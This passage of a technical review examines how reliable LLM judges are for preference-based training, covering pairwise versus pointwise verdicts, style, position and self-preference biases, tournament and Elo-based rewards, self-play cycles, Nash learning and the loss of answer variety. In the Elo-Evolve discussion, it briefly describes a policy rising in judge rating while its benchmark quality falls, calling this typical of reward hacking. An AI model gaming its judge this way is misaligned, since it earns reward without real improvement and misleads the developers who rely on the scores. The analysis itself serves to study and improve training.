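Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score, although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in those pairs, GPT-5 picked the better one 78.5% of the time, rising from 66.3% when the gap in reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores had not shown.

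Comparisons didn't always do better than scores. In a stricter test, which required picking the best of four answers and counted the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. When two answers are nearly equal, any format may have little to detect. In the preregistered test in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, scoring, ranking and comparing were all close to chance on near ties.

### Style as a distraction

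Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, provide the main evidence against comparisons. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each of four open-weight judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told that model not to change facts or correct mistakes. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers and 9% when scoring each one from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect.

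Position bias can't explain the difference, because the judges read every pair in both orders. Coarse scores might, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, however bad its judgment. Some of the rewritten answers may also have deserved to win, because many of the originals came from weak early models. The researchers didn't include a neutral rewrite to test this.

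A second experiment partly answers both objections. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, and told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed them. When they made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when that answer broke only one or two rules. Scores stayed about as accurate as before, so they still separated good answers from bad ones.

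When both answers followed every rule, their scores tied 85–93% of the time. Comparisons tied only 2–7% of the time, even though the judges could declare a tie.

Newer judges have different biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026 and two from 2024 on pairwise comparisons. To separate bias from random error, they calculated an excess:

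excess = share of verdicts that change when a cue is added − share that change when the same prompt is sent twice

If adding an emotional tone changes 12% of verdicts and resending the original prompt changes 4%, the excess is 8 points. The 2026 judges penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. But emotional tone and invented citations swayed these judges as much as they did the older models. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons, so their results don't show whether scores would be safer with current judges.

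### Forced choices

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured random error by repeating the same evaluation. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from a judge's most common verdict on that question. The rate was above 20% for 28% of questions and reached 56% for one.

The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their scores gave little reason to prefer either. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can create a winner where there is no real difference in quality.

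This doesn't make scores reliable. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and random variation accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. Averaging 50 scores showed that the answers were close, but a training run that scored each answer once would often have found a difference that wasn't there. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that human annotators were also inconsistent, especially on harder pairs.

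### What to do with a tie

Both camps describe how judges treat answers of similar quality. A judge that scores them tends to give them the same number, as with ArenaRL's bunched scores, while a judge that compares them usually picks a winner. For evaluation, a tie is the right result if the answers are equally good. In group-relative training, though, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer ties.

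*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) ran into this problem with a judge that labeled an agent's behavior as appropriate or inappropriate. The researchers switched to comparing every pair in a group of four, with half a point each for a tie. This table shows how the advantages would differ from those of a forced ranking:

| Group of four | Advantages with ties allowed | Advantages with a forced ranking |
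|---|---|---|
| One better answer, three equal | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All four equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Forcing a judge to rank equally good answers still changes the policy. If the judge orders them at random, the errors tend to cancel over many prompts and mainly slow learning. If it orders them by style, each of these rankings pushes the policy toward the style it prefers. Forced ranks are useful when the judge can detect small differences, as GPT-5 often could, and harmful when bias determines the order of similar answers.

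Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge can be inconsistent on close pairs and still rank well. They had six models rank school texts by readability, comparing each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking agreed with teachers' almost as well (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.69). Most of the inconsistency was on close pairs, where mistakes barely affect the ranking. A judge's consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted the quality of its ranking much better.

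By this standard, the most damaging result in Elo-Evolve's table is its judge's 56% accuracy at the widest gap. But Brocai and Becker's reassurance may not apply to group-relative training, because the same policy writes every answer in a group. Most pairs are therefore probably close, with few wide gaps to correct the errors.

### Position bias

Judges can also prefer an answer because of where it appears. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with judges instructed to ignore the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for the two older models.

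The order of the answers affects judges more when the answers are long or hard to tell apart. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested judges on pairs of news summaries of almost equal length. When they swapped the order, 24–53% of forced choices flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a flip rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long outputs. In *Tampered ML* (2026), capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 often preferred a sound research design to one with a planted flaw when the two were shown in one order, but not when the order was reversed.

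Some judges are much more influenced than others by the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, and small, cheap models generally did worst. Developers often use small judges because training requires so many verdicts. But price isn't the only factor. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference.

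### Preference for familiar text

Judges may also favor text that they or related models wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the text. They favored answers from their own model family about as much as they favored their own answers.

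LLM judges don't always prefer their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in style by using a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

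Some apparent self-preference may also be ordinary error. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often miss the same mistake when judging answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the judge favors its own wrong answers more than equally wrong answers from a similar model.

Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judges. Self-preference was still clear on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference), but nearly vanished on HealthBench, at 1.03. Rubrics and pointwise scores therefore don't guarantee protection against it.

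This bias probably matters more in contests between models than in tournaments. In a tournament, the same policy writes every answer, so the judge can't favor one author over another, although it may still favor answers closer to its own style. In Elo-Evolve, one of the opponents, Qwen3-8B, was from the same generation of Qwen models as the judge. The judge may have overrated that opponent's answers, making it harder to beat, but Zhao and colleagues did not test for this.

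### Testing the remedies

ArenaRL and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* run each comparison in both orders, which cancels a judge's constant preference for one position. This doubles the number of judge calls and turns many position-driven verdicts into ties, which give the policy less to learn from. It also doesn't correct for bias toward a particular style. Tripathi and colleagues swapped the order throughout, and their judges still changed 35% of their preferences.

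Allowing ties doesn't work well on its own. When Zarei and colleagues gave their judges an "Equal" option, the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose "Equal" for a pair in one order but not in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet its contradiction rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% in one layout.

The "Equal" option helped when the judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and first wrote an analysis of each. Together, the analysis and the option reduced contradictions by 44–65%. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders for only 9–29% of pairs and called 51–67% equal both times. A policy trained on these verdicts would probably learn fewer false preferences, but it would learn nothing from most pairs. Zarei and colleagues measured only consistency, so the remaining verdicts could still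 be biased.

Repeated votes reduce random error. In Yagubyan's experiment, one vote matched the majority of 50 votes 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes weren't enough. With 11 votes per comparison, ArenaRL's 240 comparisons for eight prompts would take 2,640 judge calls. Because training already averages random error over many prompts, a developer might do better to use those calls on new answers.

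A verdict that matches the judge's own majority can also be wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of questions. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%. This makes the judge's verdicts more repeatable but doesn't remove any bias in them.

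Using several judges can reduce both kinds of error, but only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap between the 2026 language models and eight cheaper models that return a probability instead of writing text. Adding a misleading cue tended to change both groups' verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A panel of such judges would still reward many of the same mistakes.

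## Does the signal stay stable as training proceeds?

Even if a judge gives sound verdicts at the start of training, its reward can change in meaning later. Training always changes the policy's answers, and the policy's opponents, the judge, and the judge's criteria may change too.

| Method | What an answer has to beat | Judge | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | Nothing, since it gets a score | Fixed | Fixed when people made the labels |
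| Tournament-GRPO | The policy's current answers | Fixed | Fixed |
| Self-play | The policy's current answers | Fixed | Fixed |
| Elo-Evolve | Stored answers, in a changing mix | Fixed | Fixed |
| Self-rewarding training | Depends on the version | Changes with the policy | Usually fixed |
| Evolving rubrics | Usually nothing | Fixed | Change during training |

### A reward without a zero

In a tournament, an answer's reward depends on the other answers the policy wrote. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that Tournament-GRPO's reward curve cannot show whether training has converged. They used the curve only to check that the reward computation was working normally, and measured progress on an outside benchmark.

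The average reward curve contains almost no information about quality. In a single tournament of eight reports, the points are always 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the average after rescaling is 0.29 whether the reports are good or bad. Reports in the required format get an extra point, so better formatting alone can raise the average to as much as 1.29. With repeated tournaments, the average also depends on how consistently the same reports win. In ArenaRL the average is always 0.5, and a policy playing against itself always wins half its contests.

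Pointwise scores have a fixed scale, but a rising score doesn't prove progress either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score kept rising after quality had started to fall. The fixed scale matters most when a policy collapses. If all eight answers become incoherent, a competent pointwise judge will give them low scores and the developer will notice. In a tournament, one of the answers will still rank first, and the average score will be the same as before.

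### More tournaments, no steady gain

Repeating a tournament should make its ranking less dependent on luck, so one would expect more repeats to give a better policy. Yang and colleagues' benchmark scores don't show this:

| Tournaments per prompt | Pairs, first epoch | Pairs, second epoch | Fours, first epoch | Fours, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
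| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The setting that scored lowest after the first epoch (one pass through the training prompts), with 41.17, scored highest after the second, with 55.09. The setting that scored highest after the first epoch, with 52.28, was the only one to get worse. Across all ten settings, the correlation between first-epoch and second-epoch scores is −0.01, so dropping the weaker settings after one epoch would have worked no better than dropping settings at random.

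Yang and colleagues suggest that comparing pairs works best early, when some reports are clearly bad, and that picking two winners from four works best later, when the reports are more alike. The averages barely support this. Pairs led by 1.3 points after the first epoch and still led by 0.3 after the second. With four tournaments per prompt, pairs pulled ahead only in the second epoch, which is the opposite of the suggested pattern.

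Chance is a simpler explanation, because each score comes from a single training run. In both formats, three tournaments did worse in the second epoch than either two or four, and it is hard to think of a mechanism for this. The dip also didn't recur when the researchers used a smaller policy or a different judge. With the smaller policy, scores after the first epoch rose steadily with the number of repeats, from 42.05 to 45.86. More repeats may have a real benefit that the noise hides, but finding it would take several runs per setting.

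Pointwise training was no steadier. With one score per report, GRPO improved the policy from 32.13 to 38.60 in the first epoch, but the policy then fell back to 32.14. Dr. GRPO, which used the same kind of score but didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, took it from 35.95 to 37.38. One would expect this difference if scores bunch together as the policy improves and the division then magnifies the small gaps that remain, though these are also single runs.

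### Concentrating on the nearest opponent

Elo-Evolve's stored opponents give its reward a fixed reference, but the mix of opponents changes as the policy's rating rises. A lower temperature T makes this change more abrupt. If the rating rises from 1500 to 1600, for example, it passes the midpoint between two of the three opponents, rated 1400 and 1700. At T = 20, the 1400-rated opponent's share of the prompts falls from 99% to 1%. At T = 200, the 1700-rated opponent gets about 55% of the prompts when the policy is at 1600, and the other two share the remaining 45%. At T = 2000, each opponent gets roughly a third throughout.

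Zhao and colleagues tried all three settings and measured win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Temperature | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 700 | Step 900 | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.1% | 47.0% | 49.6% | 50.8% | 43.6% | about 2400 |
| 200 | 46.2% | 48.1% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 51.3% | about 2300 |
| 2000 | 45.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 49.9% | 49.7% | about 2000 |

The drop from 50.8% to 43.6% is too large to be ordinary noise. Until about step 500, the run at T = 20 trained almost entirely against Qwen2.5-14B, so it nearly repeated the earlier run against that model alone. The two runs never differed by more than 1.4 points at the same step.

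Zhao and colleagues say the policy got worse because Qwen3-8B, by then its only opponent, had deteriorated. Like their explanation of the MT-Bench drop, this cannot be right, because they had stored Qwen3-8B's answers before training began. On AlpacaEval, a policy trained only against Qwen3-8B was still improving at step 500. The run at T = 200 also eventually chose Qwen3-8B as the opponent for 78% of prompts, and its win rate held up.

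A more likely cause is that the policy over-specialized. With one opponent, it only had to learn what made Qwen3-14B, the judge, prefer its answers to one fixed set of texts. The run at T = 20 later earned the highest rating of the three despite having the lowest benchmark score at step 900, a combination typical of reward hacking. The policy had also become too strong for the opponents in the pool. A player rated 2400 should beat one rated 2000 in 91% of matches. If the eight answers in a group had independent results, all eight would win in 47% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

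Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim that a policy should keep facing several opponents, which is weaker than their conclusion that T = 200 is the best compromise. The most even mix also held up, and its 1.6-point deficit at step 900 is within the margin of error. They tested no checkpoints after step 900, so the policy trained at T = 20 may have recovered later.

### Why self-play can go in circles

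In self-play, the opponent changes every time the policy does. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep moving around that cycle indefinitely.

Take the earlier example, in which people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The Nash policy gives A 25% of the time, B 25% and C 50%. Suppose the policy starts with a third each and follows SPPO's update rule, with η = 10 and no drift penalty:

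| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 49% | 12% | 38% |
| 5 | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| 11 | 9% | 80% | 10% |
| 14 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The policy moves towards A, then C, then B, then A again, and the swings get wider. This isn't an accident of the numbers. If distance means the KL divergence of the current policy from the Nash policy, each update changes it by

log Σ π(y) × exp(η × (win rate of y − ½))

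where the sum runs over the answers y. The average win rate of a policy against itself is ½, so the average exponent is zero. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the average of the exponentials is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative. The policy can therefore never get closer to the Nash policy, and it moves away whenever the win rates differ.

The average of the starting policy and the 14 updated policies gives A 29% of the time, B 29% and C 42%, which is already close to the Nash policy. The best rival would beat this average policy only 52% of the time, whereas a rival that always gave C would beat the final policy 59% of the time.

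Theorists call the first kind of guarantee average-iterate convergence and the second, which concerns the final policy, last-iterate convergence. Swamy and colleagues proved the first kind for self-play. To use their guarantee literally, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and draw one at random for each prompt. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that storing and running all those models is impractical.

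### Methods that settle

A drift penalty counteracts the outward spiral by pulling the policy back towards the starting model. Several methods with last-iterate guarantees build on this penalty, and some add a stabilizing step.

EGPO adds a look-ahead step. It first computes the policy that an ordinary update would produce, then works out which answers would beat that policy, and uses those results to update the original policy. In the example, an ordinary first update favors A most. Against the resulting policy, though, C wins 52.2% of its contests and A wins 51.4%, so the look-ahead update would favor C before the policy has moved too far toward A.

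Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact preferences, the distance from the Nash policy of the penalized game shrinks by a fixed proportion at each update:

distance after T updates ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T × starting distance

Here η is the step size and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Noisy preferences add a constant to the bound, proportional to the variance of the noise, so the policy settles near the target instead of on it. The proof assumes each possible answer has its own adjustable probability and requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. With three answers and β = 0.1, the bound halves every 49 updates. With 1,000 answers, halving it takes about 13,900 updates, and a language model has far more possible answers than that. The theorem explains why looking ahead helps, but it doesn't predict how long training a real model would take.

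In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies whose answers share parameters, as a neural network's do. Their proof of last-iterate convergence for plain self-play requires a strong enough drift penalty. Convergence is difficult to guarantee because a policy's weakness depends on its strongest opponent, and every update to the policy also changes which opponent is strongest.

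Their remedy is to add a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, called the anchor. The algorithm approximately solves the game with both penalties, makes the result the new anchor, and repeats. This proximal method converges without the condition on the original penalty, because the second penalty provides the stability and the anchor keeps moving towards the solution. In the practical version, Nash Prox, the anchor is a running average of the policy's weights.

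On a synthetic game with cyclic preferences, Nash Prox did best over 25 repetitions. Every other method made uneven progress, including EGPO, whose look-ahead step was not enough to stabilize a neural network. An online form of DPO, which labels the policy's new answers as training proceeds, diverged. The differences were smaller with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A separate Gemma model judged the answers, and Nash Prox won 56% of its contests against plain self-play and 53% against online DPO. Online DPO also narrowly beat plain self-play, despite diverging on the synthetic game. Circling therefore seems to have been a minor problem in that training run, and Nash Prox's running average may have helped for other reasons, such as smoothing out noise.

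The stability margin can shrink if developers optimize for more than the average outcome. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) studies players who give extra weight to their worst outcomes. Exact look-ahead training still converges if the drift penalty is large relative to the players' risk aversion. With noisy estimates, it reaches only a neighborhood of the solution.

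### How often do judges' verdicts form cycles?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often judges' verdicts form cycles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had recent models compare every pair in groups of four answers. The verdicts contained a cycle in 5.0% of groups for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Random verdicts would contain a cycle in 62.5% of groups.

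These rates are low, but a larger group is more likely to contain a cycle because the number of possible trios rises from four with four answers to 56 with eight. If each trio is as likely to be cyclic as in Liu and colleagues' test, a group of eight would contain between 0.7 and 2.3 cyclic trios on average. The average is probably higher in training, where one policy writes all the answers and many are close in quality.

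*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on trios of models were cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) for 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% regardless of the models, barely below the 25% expected from coin flips.

The two papers disagree about what causes the cycles. Liu and colleagues assume in their noise model that cycles are mostly random error, but don't test this directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues trace many cycles to position bias. Some cycles remained even on prompts where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the judge was applying different criteria to different pairs. Repeating the comparisons would help settle this, since random cycles should mostly disappear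 and cycles caused by shifting criteria should recur.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) argues that such cycles make the standard pipeline, which puts answers in a single order, fundamentally unsuited to learning from AI judges, but training results suggest the problem is smaller. Liu and colleagues ranked each group's answers, discarded the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, and computed rewards from the rest. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6% with plain win rates and 48.4% with pointwise scores from the same judge. The untrained model scored 49.1%. Each figure is an average of five runs. Discarding contradictory verdicts also beat plain win rates with all four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, so the benefit looks real but small.

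Cycles and near-cycles have a more visible effect on rankings of models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate against a baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. The win rates were inconsistent without forming an outright cycle. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. A policy's measured progress can therefore depend on which baseline the developer chooses.

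Combining results against many opponents into one rating helps, but the rating can still mislead. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo may rank a player first even when another player beats every rival head to head. For example, if C beats A and B by three votes to two each, and A beats B by five to zero, then A has seven votes in total and C has six, so Elo ranks A first.

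### Judges and criteria that change

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write their rubrics before training and never changed them. They took their prompts from DR Tulu, a project that trains research agents with rubrics that evolve during training. Rubrics may need revising in group-relative training because an item stops affecting any answer's advantage once all eight answers satisfy it. A policy usually learns easy items first, such as clear headings, so the rubric then needs harder items on evidence or reasoning to keep distinguishing between the policy's answers.

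Self-rewarding training uses the policy as its own judge. If the model's judging improves along with its answers, the developer doesn't need a stronger model to judge them. But errors in its judgments can compound, because the policy learns to write the answers it scores highly, and the next version may score similar answers even higher. Zhong's 60 small self-graded runs ended very differently from one another, which shows that there may be little to keep this kind of training from drifting.

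Both approaches also lose the fixed reference that makes pointwise scores useful for tracking progress. Suppose a policy's average score rises from 6.5 to 7.5 while its judge is also changing. The answers may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient. The developer can find out by having the new judge regrade the old answers. If they now average 7.2, then 0.7 of the one-point rise came from the judge and only 0.3 from the policy. This check needs stored answers and some extra judge calls, so it takes little compute compared with training. It can't detect a change in the judge that favors only the new answers, so the developer also needs a fixed judge or human evaluators for final testing.

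A developer can also change the judge by accident. The judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to one of these judges halfway through a run would turn the reward for padding into a penalty.

### Labels that stay still

Fixed human labels avoid all of this because a recorded choice never changes, but they still go out of date. The policy starts to write answers unlike the ones people compared, which was the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. People's preferences can also change. For example, users may enjoy a chatbot's enthusiasm at first and find it tiresome a year later.

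Reweighting the old labels, as Ackermann and colleagues do, helps only with the first problem. Suppose 60% of people preferred the more enthusiastic of two answers when a developer collected the labels, but only 45% prefer it now. The reward model will still score that answer 0.41 higher than the other, when it should score it 0.20 lower. More labels from the original period would make the 0.41 estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

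Developers also change their minds about which behavior to reward. Anthropic's older human labels often rewarded evasive answers, but the company later wanted its models to engage with the question.

Tastes in tone and length probably go out of date faster than judgments about whether an argument is valid, so the right age limit for a label depends on the task. With 400 fresh human comparisons, a developer could detect a fall of about five percentage points in how often a reward model agrees with people. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, this would cost only $520. The same comparisons would work equally well for checking an AI judge.

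## Does competition preserve a variety of answers?

A policy's answers can grow more alike during training even when the verdicts are sound and the reward is stable. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that training against an opponent can prevent this and preserve minority preferences that training on a reward model would erase.

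Whether they are right depends on what has to vary. One policy can give varied answers to the same prompt, a population of agents can contain varied strategies even if each agent always plays the same way, and a set of answers can cover the range of views that people hold. A developer can have any one of these without the others. For example, a model may write a hundred different stories that all express the same politics, and a developer who trains ten very different agents but releases only one loses most of the variety among them.

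### One answer or a mixture

If a policy maximizes its average score with no drift penalty, it gives the top-scoring answer every time, because any probability it puts on another answer lowers the average. The drift penalty keeps other answers alive. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that is best under both the score and the penalty:

π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

A Nash policy can mix answers without any penalty, but Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no two answers tie exactly, it does so only when no answer beats every other by a majority. If one answer does beat all the others, the Nash policy always gives that answer.

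Voting theorists knew this policy long before language models. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash training approximates a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery. A lottery assigns each option a probability. Lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(x) × q(y) × (votes for x over y − votes for y over x) ≥ 0

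where the sum runs over all pairs of options x and y.

In their example, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so reward training would always produce red. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery would always select blue. Each method therefore gives only one color, although the colors differ.

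Maximal lotteries have an advantage when several answers say nearly the same thing. In the earlier cycle, two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a reward model scores all three equally. If we add a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as A, and compare every pair equally often, C's average win rate rises to 56% because C beats both versions of A. A model trained on that reward would then always answer C. The maximal lottery still gives B and C a third of the probability each, with A and its paraphrase sharing the remaining third. Halpern and colleagues consider the effect of paraphrases a real danger for reward models, since language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers.

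### A 51–49 split

Suppose there are only two answers, and 51% of people prefer A while 49% prefer B. Because a majority prefers A, the Nash policy always gives it. Reward training without a drift penalty does too. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a near-tie like this to argue that both methods represent people badly. If two people in a hundred switched from A to B, both policies would always give B.

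A drift penalty softens this. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained policies would give A this often:

| Penalty constant β | Reward training | Nash training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

Nash training looks gentler only because its rewards are on a smaller scale. The Bradley–Terry scores of A and B differ by 0.04, while their win rates differ by 0.01. Under both methods, the mixture also depends on the starting model, which may be unrelated to what people want.

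Kim and colleagues instead propose population-proportional alignment, which requires the policy to give each answer with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like that answer best. Their method would answer A about 51% of the time and B about 49%. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Only a group that includes everyone can make the policy give its favorite answer every time.

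With more than two answers, pairwise comparisons may not reveal how many people like each one best. If half of people rank the answers ABC and half CBA, every comparison is an even split and B is nobody's favorite. If half rank them BAC and half CAB, every comparison is still even, but B is the favorite of half. No method that uses only pairwise preferences can tell these populations apart. Kim and colleagues therefore work out what shares of people could favor each answer, given the comparisons, and choose a policy close to those shares.

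When each user wants only their own favorite, answering in proportion satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. With a 51–49 split, always answering A satisfies 51% of users, while the proportional policy satisfies 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%. With a 70–30 split, the figures are 70% and 58%. The case for proportional answers rests on fairness to the minority and resistance to manipulation, and it is stronger when a user sees several answers and picks one. It doesn't apply to questions of fact, where the minority may be wrong. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional answers towards the majority winner, so a developer could treat questions of fact differently from questions of preference.

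### Are cycles almost certain?

If an overall majority winner almost never exists, the 51–49 case hardly matters, because the Nash policy will nearly always be a mixture. Liu, Long and colleagues claim something close to this. They prove that, with at least three raters and n possible answers, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 very quickly as n grows. A cycle alone isn't enough to produce a mixture, since a further answer may beat everything in the cycle. But they also show that an overall winner becomes rare. With three raters, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many answers make a winner about a tenth as likely. With many raters, it falls almost in proportion to 1/n.

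These results assume that each rater draws a ranking at random, independently of the others. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the general version, each answer has a weight, and a rater fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next answer from those left with probability proportional to its weight. No weight can be more than a fixed multiple of any other. This limit is unrealistic for language models, since most possible strings of text are gibberish that nearly everyone would rank below a sensible answer.

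The order in which the numbers grow also matters. In the general version, a rater places A above B with probability

weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. With a fixed set of answers, unequal weights and enough raters, majorities would follow the order of the weights and there would be no cycle at all. The theorem fixes the number of raters and lets the number of answers grow, so its cycles come from asking a few people about a great many answers. They don't show that the wider public has cyclic preferences.

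Real opinions also have more structure than random rankings. Suppose people differ only in how long they like answers to be, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal. The median person's favorite then beats every other answer by a majority, however many answers there are. AI judges' verdicts are also far from random. GPT-5.2's verdicts rarely formed cycles when it compared answers in groups of four.

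Even when the Nash policy does mix, it doesn't represent people in proportion. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB:

| Answer | Share who like it best | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 20% |
| C | 25% | 30% |

B has more supporters than C, but the Nash policy gives C more often. Its probabilities are set to make the policy hard to beat, so they depend on the margins between answers. Nash training can therefore preserve some minority answers, but the number of people who hold a view doesn't determine how often the policy gives it.

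### How much training narrows answers

The clearest measurements come from tasks where a program can tell two correct solutions apart. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of five such tasks, including coloring a graph so that no two neighbors match and writing Python code that can return several valid results. They measure variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt use different solutions:

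variety = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a 95–5 split gives 0.095. Accuracy doesn't enter the formula, so a model can't raise its variety just by being right more often.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three reinforcement learning algorithms reduced the variety of its answers in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

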